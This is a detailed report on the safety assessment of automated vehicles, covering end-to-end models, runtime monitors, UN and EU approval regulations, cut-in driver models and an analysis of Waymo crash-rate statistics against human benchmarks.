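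Another option is to train the model to output a list of objects along with the path. Engineers can then measure its detection rate as before, but the path might not depend on the list. The same problem affects written explanations. A model may produce the sentence "slowing for the pedestrian" when it slowed because of a shadow. Engineers can check this by removing the pedestrian from the image and running the model again. If it still slows down, the explanation was wrong, at least in that case.

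With an end-to-end model, the developer can't support a claim about the whole car with well-tested claims about its parts, so more of the evidence has to come from driving the complete system. These difficulties don't make end-to-end models less safe than others. A system with separate parts can lose information between them, and a single network may handle an unusual situation better because its developers didn't have to anticipate it.

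Regulators are beginning to work on this. In March 2025, the European Commission made a proposal on data storage for end-to-end systems, which GlobalAutoRegs lists among United Nations working papers. The group preparing the next amendments to the UN rules will discuss such systems in The Hague in December 2026, according to its agenda on GlobalAutoRegs.

### Guard layers and monitors

Since nobody can fully verify the large model, one response is to add a simpler guard layer that can be verified. The guard checks each planned path before the car follows it and brakes if, for example, the path crosses an object that radar has detected. Engineers can write its rules by hand and test them with conventional methods.

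A guard reduces what the developer has to prove about the model, but only for dangers the guard can detect. A radar guard can prevent a collision with a trailer, but not a wrong-way turn into a one-way street. The guard also has to detect the trailer on its own, preferably without relying on the model's camera, because glare could cause both the guard and the model to miss it.

A runtime monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data. One common type is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and reconstruct it. It reconstructs unfamiliar images less accurately than familiar ones, so a large error suggests that the input differs from the main network's training data. Such a monitor does not require hazardous scenarios to be identified in advance, which makes it one of the few measures aimed directly at unknown ones.

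False alarms limit the monitor's use. Suppose one image in 10,000 is truly unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 90% of those along with 1% of ordinary images. Out of a million images, it will flag 90 unfamiliar ones and about 10,000 ordinary ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are justified. At 20 images a second, it would raise an alarm about every five seconds. Developers can require several alarms in a row, but false alarms also tend to come in runs.

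A monitor that flags unfamiliar images does not measure whether they are dangerous. The network may correctly detect a purple bus that the monitor flags, and it may miss a pedestrian in a normal-looking image that the monitor does not flag.

The developer also has to decide what the car does after an alarm. SMIRK rejects the detection when an image is unfamiliar, so the car doesn't brake. This prevents needless braking for odd objects, but the car could also ignore a pedestrian in an unusual costume. That may be acceptable in a car with an emergency braking system, because a driver is there to brake. In a driverless car, the safer response would usually be to slow down, so a monitor with many false alarms would make the car drive very slowly.

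### Learning after release

Regulators and industry have so far agreed that cars should not go on learning from their own experience on the road, although this is possible in principle. According to a paper on artificial intelligence in vehicles summarised at GlobalAutoRegs, regulated safety systems are not trained incrementally in the field. Retraining a network produces a new version of the system, which needs new verification, validation and assessment. The developer has to deliver it as a controlled update under UN Regulation 156, which governs vehicle software updates.

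In *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the international motoring federation FIA preferred supervised learning, in which people label the training examples, and AI built for narrow tasks, and called this position conservative. In the discussion, the carmakers' association OICA agreed that new versions of AI software relevant to type approval need approval themselves. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 also requires re-approval of a modified AI system before it returns to operation.

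Without this rule, 8,000 robotaxis that each learned separately would soon be running 8,000 different versions of the network, too many to test. Developers can still learn from the fleet by collecting its recordings and retraining the network centrally, but the improvements reach the cars only with the next update. Until then, a car that has just encountered its first polished tank trailer remains as likely to miss the next one.

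After retraining, the developer should also compare the old and new networks' individual errors, not just their averages. Suppose the old network missed 100 of 10,000 test pedestrians and the new one misses 80. If the old network detected 30 of those 80, the update has fixed 50 misses and introduced 30. The developer should examine those 30 before release, because they may have something in common, such as dark clothing or a wheelchair. Each update also needs some fresh test data, for the same reason that an assessor keeps some scenarios secret.

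### What the UN drafters settled

Drafters of the new UN rules discussed artificial intelligence late in the process. According to GlobalAutoRegs, OICA and the suppliers' association CLEPA submitted the second revision of a working paper, ADS-17-14, on 19 December 2025 to clarify the draft's statement on the use of AI. It was one of several papers on the proposed global regulation, *Automated Driving Systems* (2025), from GRVA, the World Forum's working party on automated vehicles. GRVA amended and approved the proposal in January 2026.

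According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the proposal requires a safety case for the entire driving task. The safety case therefore has to cover any learned component that performs part of that task. A separate UN group on AI is still discussing how manufacturers should test or update such components.

CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023) held that existing UN regulations still worked for machine learning as vehicles then used it. The AI group has since become less certain, and its draft reference document of April 2026, described at GlobalAutoRegs, notes that current rules may need evaluation to deal with testing and updating AI. The draft lists end-to-end systems as a use of AI alongside perception and planning. A catalogue from the same month contains 23 risks, such as poisoned training data and road conditions that come to differ from those in the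 data, and refers to ISO/PAS 8800 and other documents that address them. The United Kingdom proposed six more that concern organisations, including a lack of independence between the people who develop a system and those who verify it.

The reference document was still unfinished in June 2026, and the group asked for until June 2027 to finish it, according to UNECE's *AI informal group status report to WP.29*. If Regulation 185 enters into force in January 2027 as planned, approval authorities will have to assess learned components without the document for at least some months.

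## What approval authorities require: scenario catalogues, audits and tests

Since 2021, approval authorities have had one rule that sets numerical requirements for safe automated driving. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers lane keeping on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The driver switches the system on and must take over when it prompts them. The original text limited the speed to 60 km/h. The January 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes by itself when it has to make an emergency stop without the driver's help.

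The car must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The Regulation determines which collisions are preventable mainly by comparing the car with a simulated human driver in three scenarios.

| Scenario | What the other vehicle does | When the car should avoid a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | Moves into the lane ahead of the car | When the gap is above a limit that depends on the difference in speed |
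| Cut-out | Leaves the lane and reveals a stationary vehicle | Whenever the car was following two seconds behind |
| Deceleration | Brakes suddenly ahead of the car | Even under full braking, unless the vehicle had just cut in too close |

At up to 60 km/h, the car also has to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in full view at no more than 5 km/h. Above 60 km/h, it only has to try to make a collision less likely.

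### One cut-in under four models

For cut-ins, the binding rule is a formula. The car must avoid the collision if

time to collision > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed between the two cars. The time to collision is the gap divided by v, measured when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The rule applies if the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that moment.

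In the earlier example of a cut-in, the automated car travels at 30 metres per second and the other car at 24, a difference of 6 metres per second. The limit is therefore 6/12 + 0.35 = 0.85 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 5.1 metres. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the automated car takes one second to slow to the other's speed, and the gap shrinks by 3 metres in that time. It shrinks by another 2.1 metres during the delay of 0.35 seconds. Under the formula, the car has to avoid a collision if the gap is 15 metres, but not if it is 5 metres.

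An annex includes the simulated driver as guidance. This driver can brake but never steers. The driver notices the cut-in when the other car strays more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, judges the risk for 0.4 seconds, and starts braking 0.75 seconds later. Braking takes another 0.6 seconds to reach its full strength of 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. In the example, the gap shrinks by 6.9 metres before the driver brakes and by about 4.1 metres afterwards, so the driver needs 11 metres in total.

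Whether the formula is stricter than the simulated driver depends on how quickly the other car moves across. If it takes 0.72 seconds to get from 0.375 metres off centre to the formula's measuring point, the gap shrinks by 4.3 metres in that time, and the driver needs 6.6 metres at that point to avoid a collision. With a gap of 6 metres, the automated car would have to avoid a collision that the simulated driver would have at about 11 km/h. But if the other car takes 1.1 seconds, the driver needs only 4.4 metres. The formula then doesn't require the automated car to avoid collisions at gaps between 4.4 and 5.1 metres, even though the driver would have prevented them. An authority could still object under the general duty to avoid preventable collisions, although that duty is vaguer than the formula.

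The annex also contains a newer model, the fuzzy safety model, whose driver anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it. The model scores danger from 0 to 1 in two ways. The proactive score is based on what would happen if the other car braked hard, at 7 metres per second squared. The critical score is based only on the present speeds. With the United Nations values, the driver in the example brakes at 1.8 metres per second squared when the gap is 80 metres. At 15 metres, the proactive score is 1 and the critical score is 0, so the driver brakes at a comfortable 4. At 8.25 metres, the critical score is 0.5 and the braking rises to 5. In each case, the driver starts braking after a reaction time of 0.75 seconds.

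The fuzzy model is closer to how good drivers behave, easing off well before an emergency. The driver in the older model does not consider the cut-in dangerous until the cars are two seconds from colliding, a gap of 12 metres in the example. A collision can therefore be preventable under one model but not the other, and the Regulation allows guidance from either.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, defines a safe distance and does not imitate a human. If a car is closer than this distance, it must brake until it has restored the gap. A driver who cuts in closer than this is to blame for a resulting collision. The distance is

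d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

where v is the car's speed, w the speed of the vehicle ahead, ρ the response time, a the car's possible acceleration during that time, b its braking afterwards, and B the hardest braking of the vehicle ahead. With the speeds in the example, a response time of 0.75 seconds, an acceleration of 2, and braking of 4 for the car and 7 for the vehicle ahead, the safe distance is 106 metres. If the car is assumed to brake at 6 instead of 4, it is 65 metres. The formula guarantees that the car can stop in time under the stated assumptions, but someone still has to choose the assumptions, and a choice that is too cautious would leave a gap that other drivers constantly fill.

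All these models assume that the car has detected the other vehicle correctly. The Regulation's three critical scenarios are traffic disturbances, in the terms of ISO 34502, and none of them tests whether a camera can detect a trailer in low sun. A separate requirement covers part of this problem, because the car must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which the system may operate, and that speed has to reflect what the sensors can do in the current conditions. A car whose detection range shrinks in glare therefore has to slow down. The manufacturer has to show that it does, but the three scenarios do not help the manufacturer decide which trailers and sun angles to test.

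### The audit behind the tests

Annex 4 of Regulation 157 covers what the specified tests leave out. The manufacturer must explain how the system works, where it may operate and why it is free of unreasonable risk. This includes risks from missed detections and sunlight even when nothing has broken, so the annex addresses the same kind of risk as ISO 21448. The authority then spot-checks whether the argument is strong enough and whether the company follows the processes it describes.

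The documentation has three parts. A short information document becomes part of the approval, and the authority keeps a fuller package as the basis for its checks. The manufacturer holds the most confidential analyses, which inspectors can read on site, and must keep them for ten years after production ends. This arrangement addresses the objection that sharing a safety case with authorities would expose trade secrets.

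The annex calls for "brief" documentation, which would be hard to reconcile with a detailed case under UL 4600. It also requires manufacturers to describe how any algorithm that keeps learning processes data, although regulators and industry have so far avoided such learning in the field. An approval records that an official found the evidence sufficient, but the manufacturer remains responsible for safety after the authority has accepted the residual risk.

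### Driverless vehicles in the European Union

Regulation 157 relies on a driver who can take over. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies to vehicles that do not rely on such a driver. It originally covered three uses: transport within a predefined area, transport between fixed points on a predefined route, and automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself after its driver has got out. A robotaxi limited to part of a city would fall under the first.

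The Commission divides scenarios into three groups. Nominal scenarios are foreseeable, non-critical situations, such as following another car. Failure scenarios involve broken components. Critical scenarios involve very unlikely conditions or insufficiencies of the system, and one example in the definition is low sunlight dazzling cameras. A manufacturer applying for approval in Europe would therefore find it hard to argue that the trailer in low sun was unforeseeable.

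The manufacturer states in its application that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk and describes its acceptance criteria, its selection of scenarios in each group, and the methods and tools it used to test them. The authority assesses the vehicle against a minimum catalogue of traffic scenarios, which includes turning and crossing at junctions. It also audits the manufacturer's safety management, judges whether the safety concept deals with the relevant hazards, and checks whether the simulation results are credible. According to the Commission, these systems are so complex that the documentation has to supplement the performance requirements and tests.

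UN Regulation 157 treats risk as unreasonable if it exceeds that of a competently and carefully driven car, whereas the European Commission rule uses a manually driven vehicle in a comparable transport service and situation as the benchmark. If the manufacturer calculates the Commission benchmark from accident records, the figure will include drivers who were drunk or looking at their phones, which makes the benchmark more lenient. For a driverless shuttle that replaces a city bus, however, the benchmark would be professional bus drivers and could be quite strict. The manufacturer and the authority have to settle which service is comparable before they can judge the result.

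### What changed in March 2026

Since 2022, European law has limited manufacturers to registering 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amends the 2022 rule in preparation for lifting this limit, starting with valet parking. The EU consolidated the amended rule on 24 March 2026. The main addition is Annex V, which sets out requirements and test scenarios for parking. A separate delegated regulation refers to this annex for whole-vehicle approval.

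A parking car may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle in its path in the direction of driving, including one that cuts in or crosses. Unlike Regulation 157, the annex makes no exception for collisions that a careful driver could not have prevented. The car must therefore drive more slowly wherever people may step out. If a child could appear from behind a pillar 2 metres ahead, a car that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared must be travelling at less than about 14 km/h to stop in time.

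In one test, the authority places the "smallest relevant object" on the car's path in up to eight locations, including behind a curve and near the top and bottom of ramps. In other tests, a sensor is covered, the wireless connection is interrupted or another vehicle claims the right of way. The manufacturer selects the scenarios that suit the system's operational design domain, but the authority can add others and sets the criteria for passing.

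The definition of the smallest relevant object is the weak point. The manufacturer specifies this object as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. If a car can detect a standing child but not a crawling one, its manufacturer could declare the standing child and pass all eight tests. The authority would then have to notice that the declared object is too large for a car park used by families. A fixed minimum size in the annex would have been simpler to enforce.

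A test of "special objects" is more promising for learned components. Objects that are hard for the car's sensors to detect are placed at random in its path. They might reflect light, have a very uniform surface or barely stand out from the background. A small polished tank would be a good choice. The authority can use objects that the manufacturer has not seen, so the test could reveal unknown hazardous scenarios as well as confirm known ones. With only a handful of objects, though, it could easily miss a weakness that affects one object in a hundred.

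The amendment also requires the manufacturer to make sure, for example through contracts, that suppliers, service providers and others involved in development or operation meet the requirements for safety management. This reduces the risk that each company assumes another has covered a scenario.

### The two UN texts of 2026

UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 cover far more kinds of driving than Regulation 157 but contain fewer numbers. According to GRVA, Japan's representative, who co-chairs the group that drafted them, told the World Forum in March 2026 that the regulations rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also notes that the draft does not prescribe a single "bright-line performance metric".

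A manufacturer first needs a safety management system, meaning the responsibilities, processes and training with which the company finds and controls risks throughout the life of the ADS. Auditors examine this system, and GlobalAutoRegs describes proposed guidance under which they would check, among other things, whether the safety policy defines objectives and how the company involves its staff in a culture of safety. Such an audit can reveal that nobody is in charge of field reports, but it can't show that a perception network detects pedestrians.

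The manufacturer then tests the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and must show that each test environment is credible. It combines the results in a safety case for the whole driving task. The authority runs confirmatory tests to check the manufacturer's claims, but these are not meant to replace the manufacturer's own testing.

Confirmatory tests can prove little by themselves. If an authority draws 30 scenarios at random from those in the safety case and the car passes all of them, the authority can conclude with 95% confidence that the car would pass at least about 90% of the scenarios. That result cannot support a claim about deaths per million hours. The tests are useful mainly for catching false claims. If the manufacturer reported no failures in 10,000 simulations and the car fails two of 30 tests, either the simulator or the report is seriously wrong.

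An annex helps manufacturers generate scenarios from the operational design domain, rather than giving them a short list like the one in Regulation 157. Deer, for example, are relevant to a car that drives on country roads but not to one confined to an underground car park. The annex lists the behaviour of animals in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The advocacy group Sentient Futures wanted to go further and include animals in the definition of other road users. At a session in May 2026, some experts asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects, and the drafters postponed the question.

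Scenarios derived from a system's operational design domain suit that system better than three standard scenarios can, and they make gaps in testing easier to trace. If the domain includes country roads but no test includes a deer, for example, an assessor can see the omission. But the list will include only scenarios that somebody has thought of.

Unlike Regulation 157, both texts leave manufacturers to work out what it means to drive as well as a competent and careful human driver. The proposed guidance treats the driver as a "technology-neutral comparator" and accepts reference-driver models as well as behaviour-based approaches. It presumes that no single approach is better, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and calls for manufacturers to explain their choice and take account of national conditions. Two manufacturers could therefore satisfy the guidance with different careful drivers, one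 who avoids a collision at a gap of 5 metres and one who does not.

The guidance document is meant to make such judgements more consistent without adding obligations. Some countries wanted to finish it early, but others feared that changing the timetable would disrupt their national procedures. The World Forum will consider it in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

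Regulation 185 could enter into force before that, but as of early October 2026 it is still a draft, and objections from 13 states by the end of January 2027 would block it. A state may also accept the Regulation but notify the United Nations that it will not apply it when it enters into force. If the Regulation enters into force on time, authorities can receive applications for about two months without adopted guidance.

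### The duty to report after sale

Authorities accept incomplete evidence at approval partly because the manufacturer has to keep collecting more. Under European law, in-service monitoring is the manufacturer's collection of data on how safely the ADS performs, from its own vehicles and other sources. In-service reporting is the part of this evidence that it gives to the authority. The UN texts also include both duties. Vehicles need a data recorder whose contents authorities can retrieve through a publicly standardised interface.

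Manufacturers report only some of what their fleets record to the authority. The draft guidance contains reporting templates and thresholds that define when an occurrence is critical, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Common thresholds let an authority compare manufacturers. But if a threshold depends on contact or hard braking, the reports will omit a car that detects a pedestrian at 12 metres and steers past. The manufacturer may know about such an event from a safety performance indicator long before the authority does.

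Another proposal for the guidance, described by GlobalAutoRegs, would have manufacturers analyse all occurrences after deployment but would not expect every analysis to lead to corrective action. This is reasonable because a driverless car can be hit from behind at a red light without being at fault. An authority would therefore have to review a manufacturer's reasons for taking no action as carefully as the corrective actions it reports.

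The European Commission proposed a further requirement in October 2026, an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet (GlobalAutoRegs). Rules written for individual crashes handle such failures badly because thousands of cars with the same software can fail at the same time, whereas human drivers make mistakes separately. The manufacturer would need to decide in advance who can stop the fleet and how to get the cars off the road without blocking it.

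### Britain, China and the United States

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. Under these principles, authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle needs a company that takes legal responsibility for how it drives. The Act contains no catalogue of scenarios, so how strict the system is will depend heavily on the principles and the regulations that implement them.

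China's representative told GRVA in January 2026 that the national rule would follow the draft global regulation but add more detailed provisions. That rule, GB 44721-2026, covers Levels 3 and 4. China published it on 30 July 2026, and it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Its dates are already fixed and, unlike those of Regulation 185, do not depend on other countries' objections.

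In the United States, which relies on self-certification, the road safety agency NHTSA asked in January 2026 for comments on whether the draft global regulation's requirements were feasible, whether they conflicted with American safety standards and how they would affect innovation (*Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). Parties to the 1998 agreement are expected to start incorporating a global regulation into national law, but a country that cannot do so may explain this in writing. The American vote in favour therefore did not bind American manufacturers.

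Congress could create one. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have required developers to submit safety assessment certifications, but the Senate did not pass it. The more recent bill that truckers criticised would require a safety case, but the requirement would add little to self-certification if the government never saw the safety case.

### Fixed tests and safety cases

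Fixed tests give comparable results, because two cars can face the same cut-in at the same speed. A small authority can run the test without knowing how either car works, and a manufacturer knows in advance what it has to achieve. These advantages are greatest when the domain is narrow, as with lane keeping or parking, because a short catalogue covers a larger share of the situations the car will meet.

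The main weakness of approval tests is that manufacturers can design for them. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars contained software that recognised the laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution only then. A manufacturer can get a misleading result for a driving system without such software, by tuning the planner to the tests. The same is true of any published scenario catalogue. The authority's right to add scenarios helps, but it does not make a short catalogue representative of city driving.

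A safety case can address hazards specific to one design, such as a learned route planner trained on few roundabouts. It also requires the manufacturer to justify its choice of tests. However, the result depends on the assessor. A skilled assessor might ask what the people labelling the images could not see, while another might accept 30,000 encounters without a late detection as proof.

Participants in the UN talks differ more in emphasis than in principle. OICA, which represents carmakers, welcomed the texts as a basis for certification and as a bridge between type approval and self-certification, and called for further harmonisation. That makes sense for companies that want to prepare one safety case for many markets. China's additional provisions put more weight on detailed national requirements. SAE International asked the drafters to clarify confirmatory testing and what happens to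 a safety case when the area of operation changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. The second question matters for any robotaxi company that moves from Phoenix to Buffalo, because a safety argument that relies on snow being rare would not hold there.

Approval authorities should use fixed tests as a minimum and the safety case for everything else. A car that hits a clearly visible pedestrian at 40 km/h should fail however good its documentation is. Even if the car passes, the manufacturer should still have to explain how it handles umbrellas and glare. The March 2026 parking rules come close to this combination. Regulation 185 relies more on the safety case, which suits its much wider scope but gives authorities fewer results they can compare.

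The drafters' agenda for December 2026 still includes how to assess the safety of the intended functionality and the comparison with a competent and careful driver (GlobalAutoRegs). Final proposals for the next round of amendments are due by January 2029 (GlobalAutoRegs). Until then, the authorities that grant the first approvals will largely decide how strict Regulation 185 is in practice.

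## Crash records of deployed fleets

Once driverless cars are in service, researchers can compare their crashes per mile with those of human drivers in the same places. This requires the fleet's mileage. Waymo is the only large American operator that publishes its mileage in detail, so almost everything known about driverless crash rates concerns Waymo's cars.

### From 56.7 million miles to 271 million

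*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) is a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers of 56.7 million miles that the company's cars drove without a human driver. It sorts crashes into 11 types and finds none in which the cars had a significantly higher crash rate than human drivers.

Waymo has since used the same methods to extend the comparison on its website. Nobody has peer-reviewed the latest update, but anyone can download the list of crashes and the mileage. The update covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The counts include crashes that other people caused.

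| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |

The intervals are calculated from Waymo's crash counts and treat the human rate as exact, so they leave out any error in the benchmark. The reduction in serious crashes was 92% at about 171 million miles, and Waymo (2026) put it at 94% at 220 million. This is weak evidence of improvement, because one more serious crash would lower the latest figure to 93%.

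### Building the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and official estimates of distance driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, where its own cars have driven little.

It then counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi fleet as good as the average driver would look 78% worse if someone compared its rate of crashed vehicles with the national rate of crashes.

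The benchmark also has to reflect which streets the robotaxis use. Suppose people have 2 injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 8 in the centre, and do 90% of their driving in the suburbs. Their overall rate is 2.6. If robotaxis do half their driving in the centre, the right benchmark is 5. Waymo reweights each city's crashes this way. It cannot yet do the same for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. People crash more often late at night, so this omission makes Waymo look worse in the comparison if its cars do an unusually large share of their driving then. According to Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, a peer-reviewed journal has accepted two newer Waymo studies of how risk differs between kinds of driving.

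Waymo corrects for injury crashes that are not reported to the police. A federal estimate puts the unreported share at 32%, so Waymo divides the police count by 0.68. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74%, not 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries, which makes those comparisons less favorable to its cars.

These choices greatly affect the results for San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports 1.27 for the whole urban area, including Oakland, without reweighting or correcting for unreported crashes. Waymo's current rate of 0.67 is 90% below the first benchmark but only 47% below the second. The years differ somewhat, and Waymo's benchmark better matches cars that mostly stay in the city itself, but the difference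 is far larger than any statistical interval around either result.

### An independent count

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, read the crash reports that operators filed from July 2021 to December 2024. They assessed whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company name on it. In that period, Waymo's cars drove 50 million miles without a driver in four cities, while people drove 222 billion miles in the same cities. Both figures exclude freeways.

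The table shows how the comparison changes with the definition of a crash. The first and third rows follow from the team's counts.

| Waymo crashes included | Number | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reported crashes on public roads | 372 | 7.4 | 4.06 | 83% higher |
| Those that people would or might report to the police | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
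| Only those that people would clearly report | 25 | 0.50 | 4.06 | 88% lower |
| Those in the second row with a known injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |

The first row is unfair to Waymo because it compares all of Waymo's crashes, however minor, with only those human crashes serious enough for a police report. Teoh and colleagues chose the second row, which has a 95% interval of 60% to 75% lower. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but that figure is based on two crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may have affected the San Francisco result.

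This study answers much of the objection that Waymo's researchers are evaluating their own company's safety. IIHS still had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures and crash descriptions. However, Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage more than threefold for a 68% reduction to appear where there was none.

### Objections to the comparison

The average driver may be too low a benchmark. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance data partly address this objection. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest generation of cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle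 Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reinsurer Swiss Re produced these figures with Waymo, so they are not fully independent.

A comparison with human drivers of newer cars still includes people who are drunk or tired. Teoh and colleagues warn that a fleet is not necessarily safe just because it has a lower crash rate than humans. The comparison also does not show whether Waymo meets the United Nations criterion of a competent and careful driver, because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover or how often they crash.

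A more technical objection is that an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison, 31 were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found an injury in 28% of the more severe driverless crashes across all operators, compared with 66% of similar human crashes. Among occupied robotaxis, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes.

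*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger. If a robotaxi drives two miles for every mile with a passenger, an 82% reduction in risk per mile is only a 64% reduction per mile with a passenger.

Waymo's total also combines all its software versions. The company argues that splitting the miles would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that researchers routinely pool different manufacturers' systems when they study emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the overall effect so far, but a bad update would barely change the total. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes for a month, it would add about 12 crashes to the 183, and the reduction would fall from 82% to 81%. A monthly count would show the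 change much more clearly, rising from about 12 injury crashes to about 23.

The operator also decides where its cars drive. Waymo's cities have no appreciable snow, and in May 2026 the company paused its freeway service because of problems around construction sites. These restrictions don't undermine the results for the service as it runs, but the results provide little evidence about driving in snow or on freeways.

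### What the mileage shows about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low for statistically significant results. In the IIHS data, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than Kalra and Paddock's 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, partly because a fatal crash between two vehicles counts twice. At the IIHS rate, vehicles driving 271.3 million miles would be in roughly six fatal crashes.

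Waymo has had at least one fatal crash. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a federal report from September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road, was hit by an oncoming car and died in hospital. The total number of fatal crashes should be at most three, since Waymo lists only three crashes with a serious injury or worse, although some police reports may still be outstanding.

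| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Chance of so few at the human rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 6.3% |
| 3 | 15% |

Waymo's record would be significant evidence, at the 5% level, that its cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human-driven ones if they had been in one fatal crash, but not if they had been in two. Even with one, the 95% upper limit on their rate would be 1.75 per 100 million miles, only about 21% below the human benchmark. That benchmark also lacks Waymo's adjustment for the streets its cars use, and a modest change in the benchmark could reverse the conclusion.

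The large reduction in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely. Estimating how much lower would require assuming that serious-injury crashes are no deadlier with robotaxis than with human drivers, and three crashes are too few to check that.

### The Standing General Order

Except for the one based on insurance claims, these American comparisons use reports filed under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report crashes in which automation was engaged within the preceding 30 seconds. The agency wanted to find defects that might justify a recall, so it set the reporting threshold very low. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported, neither party's speed changed by 1 mph or more.

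An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 raised the threshold for property damage to roughly the level at which drivers must call the police, so any later fall in reports may come from the new rule rather than from safer cars. The reporting form also had no ZIP code field from June to September 2025. In July 2026, Teoh and colleagues asked for further changes, including mandatory reporting of monthly mileage for each location, one main record per crash and limits on how much text companies may black out.

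Mileage is the most important omission from the federal crash records. Infobae reports that Waymo had 797 crashes on the record in six months, but calculating a crash rate also requires the miles driven. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that incident reports are useful for noticing events, but that comparing safety requires knowing how much opportunity there was for those events to occur. The records also omit incidents in which a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, unless there is a crash.

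The entries are hard to use even for the crashes they cover. Jang reduced 3,773 filings to 2,668 separate incidents, because companies file updates and two companies may report the same crash. For a driverless car, Waymo enters "none" as the operator, while Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, entered a remote operator. A researcher who selected only "none" would get 456 incidents from 2021 to 2024, all but one from Waymo.

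Companies also write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to identify the striking vehicle from these descriptions. Of 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle, the model classified only seven that way. Human readers may notice more, but they depend on the same text.

### Other operators

Cruise's record is the strongest reason not to treat Waymo's as typical of the technology. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared crash rates in San Francisco and found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. They had only about a million driverless miles from Waymo and three-quarters of a million from Cruise. Cruise ended its driverless service in October 2023. Amazon's Zoox had ten crashes in the IIHS sample that people would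 or might have reported to the police, but nobody outside the company can tell whether that is a good record without knowing its mileage.

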